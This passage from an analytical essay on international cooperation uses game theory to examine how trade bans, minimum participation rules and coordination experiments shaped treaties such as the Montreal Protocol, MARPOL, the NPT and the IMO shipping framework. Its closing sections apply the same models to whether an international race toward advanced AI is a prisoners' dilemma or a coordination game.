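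Ratifying never leaves a country worse off and sometimes leaves it better off, so the country doesn't have to guess what the others will do. This depends on setting the minimum number of members at the right level. If the treaty took effect with ten members, the tenth country to ratify would trigger it and lose 0.5, so that country would refuse. A minimum of 20 would let any country delay the treaty to bargain for better terms.

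In the original dilemma, a requirement that all 20 countries ratify wasn't credible. With the trade ban, a country that refuses gets 0.95 instead of 2, even if the other 19 go ahead. Kyoto also had a minimum participation rule, but nothing in the treaty made countries worse off for staying out, and Barrett found that the rule did little to change behaviour.

Barrett and Dannenberg say that negotiators set the Montreal Protocol's minimum participation level with reference to the tipping point. The wording of Article 16 doesn't show whether they had calculated one, and they may have chosen two-thirds because it is a common threshold for a large majority. But because they defined the minimum as a share of consumption, the treaty could take effect only once it covered most of the market.

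### What made countries ratify

The Montreal Protocol's universal membership doesn't prove that its trade ban worked. Countries might have joined one after another because news about the ozone hole alarmed all of them, or because switching to substitutes was getting cheaper.

Wagner (2016) tried to separate these influences in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, using the dates on which countries ratified. In Wagner's model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. Countries would therefore join gradually even if they paid no attention to one another. The model estimates whether one country's membership makes others join sooner, as in a coordination game, or later, as free riding would suggest. Barrett and Dannenberg report Wagner's result that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol caused other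 countries to follow because of the trade restriction.

This is the best statistical evidence for the tipping account, but it has limits. Each country ratifies the original treaty only once, and no similar treaty without a trade ban exists for comparison. The estimates also depend on the model's assumption about how the benefits of membership grew. If a new scientific finding or a new substitute suddenly made membership more attractive to many countries, they might seem to be following one another.

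Russia openly broke its obligations in the 1990s and changed its behaviour in response to large compensation programmes and threats to restrict trade. This is better evidence of what made a member comply than of why countries joined.

The main rival explanation is that ozone was an easy problem. In a 2026 blog post, Jehn emphasises that only a few countries and companies produced CFCs, and that the chemical company DuPont supported regulation once it was well placed to sell substitutes. CFCs were one product among many for these companies, whereas an oil company that gives up fossil fuels has little left to sell. Barrett accepts much of this. Ozone loss harms every country, the substitutes were fairly cheap, and CFC makers were best placed to produce them. In a footnote to the 2008 paper, Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", but argues that protecting the ozone layer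 looks easy only in hindsight.

Self-interest was especially strong in the United States, where the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths, according to official American estimates. In the model, b may have been above 1 for the United States, in which case it would have gained by acting alone. It restricted CFCs before there was a treaty, as did Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union, which were also major producers, opposed regulation at first.

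Industry's role is harder to judge because its position changed. Many policy experts think the treaty succeeded because DuPont wanted it to, according to Inside Climate News. CFCs were no longer under patent or earning the company much, and it had researched replacements. Yet DuPont representatives told the US Congress in 1987 that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, remembers industry opposing the treaty until the day it was signed. Companies that had shown almost no alternatives at an event just before the signing then found they had more than they expected. Andersen is not a neutral witness, having spent a career supporting the protocol, but the congressional testimony supports his account. At least some of the enthusiasm for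 substitutes resulted from the treaty.

The two explanations fit different countries. The United States and the Nordic countries had reasons to act without a trade ban, so their early membership is weak evidence about the ban's effect. India had no such reasons, and it joined after the ban and the fund had changed its options. The ban was also more powerful because there were few producers. Once the main ones had joined, an outsider could hardly buy the chemicals anywhere. A trade ban on a product that dozens of countries make would have a much smaller g, and might have no tipping point.

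### Seals, tankers and nuclear technology

Negotiators have also used measures other than a ban on trade in the harmful product. North Pacific fur seals breed on a few islands, most of which belonged to the United States or Russia, and spend much of the year at sea. By the early twentieth century, Canadian and Japanese hunters were shooting them from boats. Many of the seals they shot sank, and many others were females with pups, so hunting at sea killed far more seals than it yielded skins. In 1911, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, signed a treaty to stop hunting at sea.

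Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* attributes the treaty's success to five features: it banned hunting at sea, redistributed the catch, enforced participation, enforced compliance and deterred newcomers. The redistribution was the pull incentive. The United States and Russia each gave Canada and Japan 15 per cent of the skins they took on their islands. Canada and Japan could earn money from the seals without sending out boats, and stood to lose that income if they resumed hunting. Members also refused to import sealskins without an official certificate, which closed their markets to hunters from other countries.

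The treaty had only four parties, and any one of them could have ruined it by continuing to hunt, so no government could assume its choice made no difference, as a country outside the agreement can in the 20-country dilemma. The treaty also produced its own funding, because ending the wasteful hunt left more seals to share. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, depends on governments agreeing to new contributions every three years.

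Negotiators made rules on oil pollution from tankers easier to enforce by regulating how the ships were built. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and then pump the oily water into the sea. Earlier treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge, but nobody could watch every ship on the open ocean. MARPOL, a treaty negotiated in the 1970s, required new large tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has them.

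According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the tanker standard spread because coastal states wanted to keep non-complying tankers out of their ports and because the standard became more valuable as more states adopted it. A shipowner can avoid a few small ports that require separate tanks, but if most large importers require them, a ship without them is worth much less, wherever it is registered. Each port state also protects its own coast by turning away a non-complying tanker, so its threat to do so is credible for much the same reason as Montreal's ban. No country had to be paid for the standard to spread.

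Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can supply it promise to help. Export controls add pressure, because the treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material to a state without recognised nuclear weapons unless that material is under inspection. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls.

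Restraint is also partly a coordination problem, since many states want nuclear weapons only if their rivals have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg later completed their ratifications together in May 1975.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's incentives have been too weak to sway states that strongly wanted the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Access to reactors does little to persuade a government that believes its survival depends on a nuclear weapon. Many states that gave up the option, such as West Germany and Japan, also had American military protection, so it is difficult to tell how much the offer of technology contributed.

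The threat to withhold technology is also less secure than the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. An export control on reactors or advanced computer chips costs the exporter a sale, which another supplier may take. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had kept its weapons and remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India promised to put its civilian reactors under inspection and to continue its pause in nuclear testing, but it was also a large market that several members wanted to supply.

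## How agreements built on coordination go wrong

The Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened the penalty for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it exempted India. Agreements can also fail even when the incentives are sound and every country would gain if all joined, because each must decide before it knows what the others will do.

### When nobody wants to go first

Groups of 14 to 16 students faced this difficulty in experiments that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and received, in dollars,

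$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own effort})$$

If everybody chose an effort of 7, each player got $1.30, the best result in the game. If everybody chose 1, each got $0.70. Any effort level is an equilibrium if all the players choose it, because choosing more would waste the extra effort and choosing less would lower the player's own payoff. But a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10.

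The players in groups started with widely differing efforts. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72 per cent of them had dropped to the lowest effort within ten rounds. Pairs with the same payoffs did far better, and 90 per cent of players who kept the same partner reached the highest effort within seven rounds.

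The larger the group, the more confident a player must be in each of the others. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, that partner has to be more than 50 per cent likely to choose 7. With 14 others deciding independently, each has to be more than 95 per cent likely to choose 7.

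The experimenters also tried making effort free, and almost everyone then chose 7. But when the cost returned, 84 per cent of the players fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. A temporary subsidy that gets countries to act together may therefore achieve little once it ends.

Few treaties depend entirely on the least cooperative member, as disease eradication does. In a related experiment, payoffs depended on the median effort in groups of nine, so one laggard couldn't spoil the result. The groups stayed at their initial median rather than collapsing, even though all the players would have earned more at a higher one. This gives negotiators reason to worry about a treaty's opening terms, since members may get used to a weak first version.

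Unlike these students, governments can talk to each other. *When and Why* (Devetag, 2007), a survey of later experiments, concludes that there are many ways to engineer success. The results for pairs suggest that one way is to start with a small group. Coordination failure is also fairly easy to recognise. Governments sincerely say that they would act if the others did, but hardly any ratify. A free rider, by contrast, would hold back even after everyone else had joined.

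### When countries won't give up on the better outcome

Countries may also never reach the coordination game, because they keep trying to cooperate in the dilemma. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015), groups of five students in Magdeburg voted on which game to play, in public and by simple majority. Each group voted four times and played the chosen game for five rounds after each vote.

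| Game | Payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if everybody contributes | Other contributors needed before contributing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | 5 | 10 | No number is enough |
| Tipping game, no extra cost | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Tipping game, extra cost of 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Twenty groups chose between the dilemma and the tipping game without the extra cost. Eleven picked the tipping game at once, and the other nine switched to it at the next vote. Another 20 groups chose between the dilemma and the costlier tipping game. All of them began with the dilemma, where they could in principle earn 10 rather than 8, and ten never left it. Contributions in the dilemma fell from 39 per cent in the first five rounds to 10 per cent in the last five. At that lower level, each player earns about 5.5 per round. In every group that voted for a tipping game, everyone eventually contributed.

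The trapped groups had cooperated somewhat better than the groups that switched, and this partial success cost them money because it kept them hoping. A typical player from one trapped group recommended the dilemma to future players and wished them "a more cooperative group than the one I had". Barrett and Dannenberg can't rule out that these groups would have failed in the tipping game too. But this is less likely because players who had voted for the dilemma and lost the vote generally earned more after the switch than before it.

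Voting itself seems to have helped groups coordinate. When 20 further groups had to play both games before they could vote, five failed to coordinate in the tipping game, and none of those five chose it afterwards. When groups voted first, players who supported the tipping game showed the others that they expected it to work. A government can likewise use a public declaration to show others that it expects an agreement to work. A failed first attempt may discourage governments from trying again.

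Negotiators on oil pollution behaved much like the reluctant groups. For more than fifty years they tried to limit tankers' discharges before turning to MARPOL's equipment standard, which was more expensive and reduced cargo space. In 2015 Barrett and Dannenberg saw widespread recognition that Kyoto's approach had failed, and thought governments might be ready to try another. The Paris Agreement, adopted that December, did not resolve the dilemma. If governments behave like the trapped groups, the modest results of their pledges may keep them from trying a more effective approach.

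### When a link to trade fails

A trade penalty can create a tipping point, but countries have to adopt the penalty and then get past that point. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested both steps experimentally with groups of five. When trade was not linked to the public good, players earned a secure amount from trade and faced an ordinary dilemma over contributing to the public good. When the two were linked, contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other. The experimenters chose payoffs that made the linked game a coordination game, so the test was favourable to linking.

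In half the groups, a single player's vote could impose the link on everyone, much as one government might start using tariffs on its own. The other groups could link only through something like a treaty, which took effect if the number of players voting for it reached the tipping point. Those who had voted for it then had to contribute for five rounds.

| | Large gains from trade: one vote | Large gains from trade: treaty | Small gains from trade: one vote | Small gains from trade: treaty |
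|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players needed to reach the tipping point | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Groups that linked at the first vote | 80% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Groups that ever linked | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Groups that then coordinated well | 15 | Almost all 19 | Fewer than 10 | 15 |

The treaty took longer to adopt but was safer. When trade gains were small and one vote was enough to link, all 20 groups linked immediately and earned an average of 10.8 per round, slightly less than the 11.3 they had earned without a link. After a failure, groups in the one-vote versions kept failing or gave up the link in 15 of 18 cases. Groups that were slow to adopt a treaty still had a good chance of adopting one later.

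A majority vote alone didn't produce this advantage. In a further version, when players voted by the same majority but could then do as they liked, they did no better than the groups where one vote was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, conclude that success needs both a majority and a commitment by that majority. A declaration by 40 governments that they favour a carbon tariff is therefore worth much less than a treaty that obliges them to cut emissions once it takes effect.

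Nordhaus's simulations of climate clubs are more reassuring, but a computer algorithm selects the equilibrium, so they don't show whether real governments would find it. Depending on the carbon price and the tariff, a simulated club attracts every country, some countries or none. When it attracts every country, readers can't tell whether each would join whatever the others did, or only if enough others joined first. In the second case, the same club could also end up empty. In laboratory experiments, groups with identical payoffs did end up at opposite extremes.

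The experiment had five students choose from a payoff table, which is very different from governments negotiating over trade. It also assumed that players would cooperate on trade if trade was not linked to climate change. Real governments that link the two might put cooperation on trade at risk as well. The warning sign is a government that announces penalties before it has partners, because it then faces retaliation without enough members to make joining worthwhile. Barrett and Dannenberg leave open whether the gains from trade are large enough to turn climate change into a coordination game.

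### When countries want different rules

The coordination games so far had one equilibrium that everybody preferred, but countries often agree that they need a common rule and disagree about which one. Suppose countries A and B have different technical standards and both would gain from sharing one. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
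| **A uses B's standard** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Either standard is an equilibrium once both countries use it. If both use A's, B gets 2 and would get only 1 if it alone switched back to its own, so neither country needs the threat of a penalty to stay with the shared standard. The difficulty comes before they settle on a standard, when each country hopes the other will switch.

Arthur Stein, Duncan Snidal and Stephen Krasner developed this point in political science during the 1980s and early 1990s. Stein distinguished between agreements that must stop states from cheating and agreements that only have to settle on one outcome, and noted that states may rank the possible outcomes differently. Snidal argued that coordination agreements are stable once they exist, but that states may fight over which one to adopt. Krasner studied international communications, including the allocation of radio frequencies,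 where states broadly wanted common rules. He argued that the important question was who would gain most from those rules, and that power often decided the answer.

Snidal treated dilemmas and coordination problems as different situations that states face. Barrett and Dannenberg add that negotiators partly choose their situation, since they write the rules. This gives negotiators more options, but also more to argue about.

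Fearon's 1998 article explains why such arguments can last so long. If the payoffs in the table are yearly and the standard will stay in use for 20 years, B gets 40 in total by giving way at once. If it holds out for five years and then wins, it gets 5 in those years and 60 in the remaining 15. If B expects to win in the end, it gains by holding out for up to 13 years, and A can make the same calculation. If the standard were to last only three years, B would gain by holding out for one year but not for two. A long future makes it easier for states to enforce a deal, as folk theorems suggest, but it also makes them bargain harder over the terms.

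Compensation can help. If A pays B 1 a year to adopt A's standard, each gets 3. Countries can also trade concessions on several standards at once, or agree on a shorter term so that less depends on the first choice.

Welsh finds in *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* that a dispute of this kind matters more than free riding in preparing for pandemics. In 2005 governments revised the International Health Regulations, the main rules on reporting outbreaks, and required every state to build up its disease surveillance. Rich countries gained early warning, while poor countries got new duties without a mechanism to pay for them and often lacked the means to act on a warning. Many never built the required capacity. In later talks on a pandemic treaty, developing countries resisted further duties unless money came with them, an objection that more reassurance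 about other states' compliance wouldn't have met.

Negotiators can recognise this failure when governments say they support an agreement but each brings its own draft, and the talks are mostly about who pays or whose industry has to adapt.

### When a powerful country punishes supporters

A country that dislikes an agreement can impose its own penalties on countries that join. In the 20-country trade example, joining becomes worthwhile once 14 others have joined. If one powerful country stays out permanently and imposes a penalty of 0.3 on every country that joins, the tipping point rises to 16. If the penalty is above 0.85, a country is better off staying out even when all the others except the powerful one have joined, so the good equilibrium disappears.

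The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, has faced such a threat since 2025. That April its members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which combines a gradually tightening fuel standard with a charge on emissions above the permitted level. It would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

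The design looked promising. The framework would become part of MARPOL, which port authorities enforce on visiting ships wherever they are registered. The charge would raise $10 billion to $15 billion a year, some of which would subsidise cleaner fuels.

The United States tried to stop the IMO's Net Zero Framework. In October 2025, before the vote on adoption, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy warned that countries backing the framework could face sanctions, tariffs, new port fees or visa restrictions on ships' crews. They also threatened sanctions against individual officials, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework*. Governments then approved a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year.

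A minimum participation rule normally protects early supporters, but it could not protect them from these threats. The United States threatened governments for backing the framework, so they could suffer even if it never took effect. Public voting helped students coordinate, but it would also have shown Washington which governments to punish.

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to end work on the framework. Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other oil producers also opposed it, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), though the draft survived the spring session unchanged. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that by September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system of charges and rewards.

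That majority has not produced a decision. Five days of talks in late November ended without an agreed text, and several delegations argued that MARPOL's rules on air pollution can't include mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). On 4 December governments postponed adoption again, this time to 2027, according to HeadTopics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year* (2026). Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) reports that governments are also reopening key provisions of the draft.

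It is hard to say how much of this the American threats caused, because oil exporters had their own reasons to resist, cleaner fuels are still very expensive, and governments disagree over the terms. Saudi Arabia wants shipowners to invest directly in projects that cut emissions, while several European and Pacific island governments insist on a mandatory charge. Other delegations firmly rejected Japan's proposal for contributions that shipowners would direct themselves. But governments that had approved the draft in April 2025 voted in October, just after the threats, to delay it, which gave opponents another year to reopen the text.

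Supporters could promise to share the cost of any retaliation, or adopt the measure together, so that the United States would have to penalise many trading partners at once, which would cost it more. A secret ballot would hide which countries support the measure, and with that the evidence that enough of them are willing. Tuvalu's transport minister has suggested going to the International Court of Justice. A ruling might add pressure, but it would not remove the penalties.

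### The Kigali Amendment and the EU's border charge

Two other climate measures have made more progress. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol and requires countries to cut their use by 80 to 85 per cent over about three decades. More than 160 countries have ratified it. Its restrictions on trade with countries that haven't joined don't start until 2033. Negotiators made these restrictions conditional on at least 70 ratifications, a threshold the amendment passed long ago, so a country considering staying out can already see that most of the market will be in countries that have joined.

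Kigali also began with the support of the two largest economies. Barrett and Dannenberg note that in June 2013 the United States and China agreed to work together to reduce HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. American chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes, and the US government wasn't threatening countries that signed. The amendment's success therefore doesn't show that it could have withstood the pressure that stopped the shipping framework. Its current problem is the shortfall in the Multilateral Fund.

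The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism doesn't require other countries' agreement. Since 1 January 2026, importers of iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the emissions from making them, with the first payments due in 2027. The charge starts small and rises until 2034, as European producers lose their free emission permits. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

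This deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon. If European importers have to pay €70 for a tonne of emissions from a foreign steelworks, the steelworks' own government can charge it €70 instead and keep the revenue. The government gains from this whatever other countries do, so there is no tipping point. But a country that sells a tenth of its steel to Europe has this reason only for that tenth, and could tax its exports while leaving the rest of its production untaxed. The border charge mainly protects European producers from leakage, and gives other countries a much weaker incentive than a club that penalises a country for its total emissions.

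The EU could introduce the charge by passing its own law, whereas the shipping framework needs the votes of governments that the United States can threaten one by one. Russia still challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and that August the EU promised the United States that it would work on applying it more flexibly. A large market can act without a treaty, but it may still have to bargain over how strictly it applies its rules.

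### When the problem was never one of coordination

Negotiators can also misjudge which kind of problem they face. Barrett warned in 2000 against treating every problem as a coordination game. He also described a confusing mixed case, in which trade sanctions against outsiders may make joining a treaty a coordination game while supplying the public good remains a dilemma.

In the 20-country example, the trade ban means that leaving a full treaty cuts a country's payoff from 2 to 0.95. But a country that stays in the treaty, keeps its trade and quietly stops acting gets 2.85. The ban gives every country a reason to be a member but no reason to do what members promised. Negotiators also have to apply the penalty to members that break the rules, and they need to be able to detect violations.

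Payments can shift a dilemma without resolving it. In Barrett's account, the Montreal Protocol's fund shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts in poor ones. A negotiator could not have seen this from the growing membership alone.

Compliance statistics can hide the mistake for years. In 1996, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom attributed high compliance to undemanding treaties and proposed looking at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done anyway. Suppose that every country would cut a pollutant by 10 per cent without a treaty. A treaty that requires a 10 per cent cut gets perfect compliance but no additional reduction. If another treaty requires 30 per cent, and half the countries comply while the rest cut 10 per cent, the compliance rate is only 50 per cent but the average cut rises to 20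 per cent.

Successful treaties are a biased sample because governments tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep, and they often drop or water down the others before anyone can count them as failures. Researchers who compare treaties that rely on coordination with treaties that rely on enforcement may therefore be comparing easy problems with hard ones. Barrett and Dannenberg turned to experiments partly because nobody can rerun a real treaty under different rules.

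The same caution applies to Kigali's membership. Most developing countries had to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024 but don't have to make their first 10 per cent cut until 2029. India and several Gulf states have until 2032. Many governments have therefore joined without yet having to do anything very costly. Their behaviour in the 2030s, when the cuts get deeper and the trade restrictions apply, will be better evidence than the number of ratifications in 2026.

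A treaty that every country joins quickly and obeys from the first day may not have changed what its members do, especially if they keep asking for exemptions whenever someone proposes a stricter version. To check, negotiators can forecast before the treaty takes effect what each country would do without it, and later compare that forecast with the results. The comparison is most informative for countries that at first refused to join, as India did with the treaty on CFCs.

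## Which kind of problem advanced AI is

Forecasting what each country would do without a treaty is harder for AI than it was for CFCs, because researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much a lead in it is worth. Most of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be at least as good as capable people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Companies openly pursue both. The feared disasters include developers losing control of such a system, someone using one to seize power, and a war to stop a rival from getting one first.

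### Research, security and restraint

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues treat protection from these dangers as a global public good. This protection has several parts, and countries' efforts combine differently in each.

Safety research is mostly a single best effort, since somebody only has to discover a method for controlling powerful AI once. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, put it in the same class as asteroid defence and expected governments to make a substantial attempt at it if they weren't racing each other. That fits Barrett's rule for such goods, because a developer that wants to use a powerful system needs to control it. However, research that makes a system safer often makes it more capable too, so governments may keep the results from their rivals. A discovery also protects nobody until developers use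 it, and they have a reason not to if it slows them down.

Security standards have a weakest link, because anyone who steals a trained model has the same model as its developer. The least secure copy therefore determines who can get it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level security scale on which the top level can withstand the best-funded state hackers. Experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three. Companies have their own reason to improve security, because theft would wipe out their lead, so part of the improvement needs no treaty. Safety rules also have a weakest link, because developers may move to the country with the loosest rules. Blomquist and colleagues call this form of leakage "regulatory flight".

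Holding back at the frontier, where developers build the most capable AI systems, is a case of mutual restraint. Unlike cutting emissions, it achieves little unless every developer near the frontier joins in. A country that burns less coal slows warming a little whatever other countries do. But if the leading AI developer stops and its closest rival carries on, the dangerous system still arrives, only slightly later. This dependence on others could make restraint a coordination problem, but only if a lead over the others is worth less than the safety that everyone would share.

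### When a lead is worth more than safety

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered, "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a firm in a prisoners' dilemma could give the same answer, because it too would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and saying so would not commit it to pausing.

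Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race in 2016. Each team chose once how much safety to give up for speed. Giving up more safety made a team more likely both to finish first and to cause a disaster. Competitive pressure and knowledge of rivals' progress both increased the danger. The model capped the harm from a disaster at the value of winning, which made taking risks more attractive.

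*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the race to build AGI is a lasting prisoners' dilemma. It gives each country a payoff of 3 if both hold back, 4 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 1 for holding back alone. It contrasts this with overfishing, where the gains from cheating shrink as the fish disappear, countries meet again every season and everyone can see the damage. The advantage of leading in AI doesn't shrink in this way. The first country to build AGI might also end the contest for good, and countries can't easily see how far their rivals have got.

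The essay predicts that climate change will become a coordination game as the damage mounts. This is too hopeful, because Barrett found that it requires countries to know quite precisely where catastrophe begins. The essay also raises an objection to its own view of AI. A country that races alone gets the payoff of 4 only if it can control what it has built, and racing makes that less likely. If losing control is likely enough, racing alone could be worth closer to 1 than to 4. The dilemma would then last only as long as governments believed they could race and win.

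Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when a lead is large enough to create a dilemma. In their model for the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets to AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also bear a cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but a country at the normal pace has only a chance x, below one half, against a rival that accelerates. The game is a prisoners' dilemma if

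$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

and a coordination game if c is the larger side.

Suppose coming first is worth 12, coming second is worth 2, and x is 0.3. If neither country accelerates, each expects 7. A country that accelerates alone expects 9 − c, so it gains only if c is below 2. If x were 0.45, it would gain only if c were below 0.5. Keeping x at 0.3 but reducing the difference between coming first and coming second from 10 to 2.5 would also lower the limit on c to 0.5.

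In this model, a country whose rival accelerates always does best to accelerate too, because one reckless country is enough to impose the full cost on both. The countries can therefore end up racing even when c is large.

A single experimental game can reward unsafe play in each round but safe play overall. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more in every round whatever the other player does, but the risk of disaster from unsafe play builds up over the game. Two players who always play safe can expect to earn 59 each over the whole game, while two who always play unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do better by always playing safe if the risk of disaster from always playing unsafe exceeds about 13 per cent.

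*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, claims that AI is even harder to govern than nuclear weapons were. Its points about verification and the mixing of military and commercial uses are reasonable. But it lists defection as the dominant strategy among the features of AI development, and whether defection is dominant is the point in dispute.

### From a dilemma to a coordination game in three steps

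Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country should not race even for selfish reasons. They use four symbols for what a country gets:

- N if neither country races
- R if both race
- UR if it races unilaterally while the other holds back
- UN if it unilaterally holds back while the other races

They start with a ranking that they attribute to supporters of racing, and revise it three times.

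| Reason for the change | N | UR | R | UN | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing is never worse, and sometimes better |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Coordination game |

Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. Under the final ranking, N > UR > R > UN, a player's best reply is to do whatever its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing.

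The premise behind the first revision is that racing increases several dangers at once. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. Solving the technical problem of controlling AI also wouldn't stop someone from misusing it or starting a war over it. This is a good argument against both countries racing, but on its own it doesn't stop either from wanting to race.

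For the second revision, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. It might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals could steal its model or attack its data centres before it got that far. This lowers UR to the level of N, so racing no longer brings any gain against a rival that holds back. A cautious government would still race, because racing is better than holding back if the rival races.

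The last revision therefore determines which kind of problem advanced AI is, but it is also the least well supported. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise N from 3 to 5 partly because cooperation and deterrence could reduce the risks, and they think cooperation is more likely to work with verification and enforcement. If a joint pause is worth 5 only when somebody enforces it, we can't conclude from the ranking that coordination would be enough without enforcement.

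Lowering UR again would be a more direct route. A country racing alone could also lose control of its AI, and the first revision leaves that danger out of UR. If counting it brings UR below 3, the countries are in a coordination game even with N at 3. Katzke and Futerman (2024) come closer to this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, and conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for this kind of coordination game. Governments would have to believe that racing threatens their own survival, and not just their rivals'.

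The order of R and UN is uncertain too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival certainly will. If extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, UN could be better than R. Each country would then do best by holding back whatever its rival did, and wouldn't need a treaty to do so.

### How bad a catastrophe must be for a moratorium to hold

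*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces such rankings with a model that gives numerical thresholds. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins after pausing causes none. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. A catastrophe harms each state by C.

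If s is the chance that a racer's win is safe (0.85 here) and q is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, the state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)q - 1$$

and pauses even against a racing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)q - 1$$

B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in the equations, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. When σ is larger, luck matters more and cutting corners helps less.

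For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds.

| Winner's advantage W | Unpredictability σ | C above which a joint pause holds | C above which each state pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

When C, the harm from catastrophe, falls between the values in the last two columns, the states are in a coordination game, which the paper calls "Trust". Below that range both race ("Preemption"), and above it both pause without needing assurance ("Safe Harmony"). In the top row, a joint pause holds if C is more than about 1.6 times the gain from a safe win. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would probably put C far higher than that.

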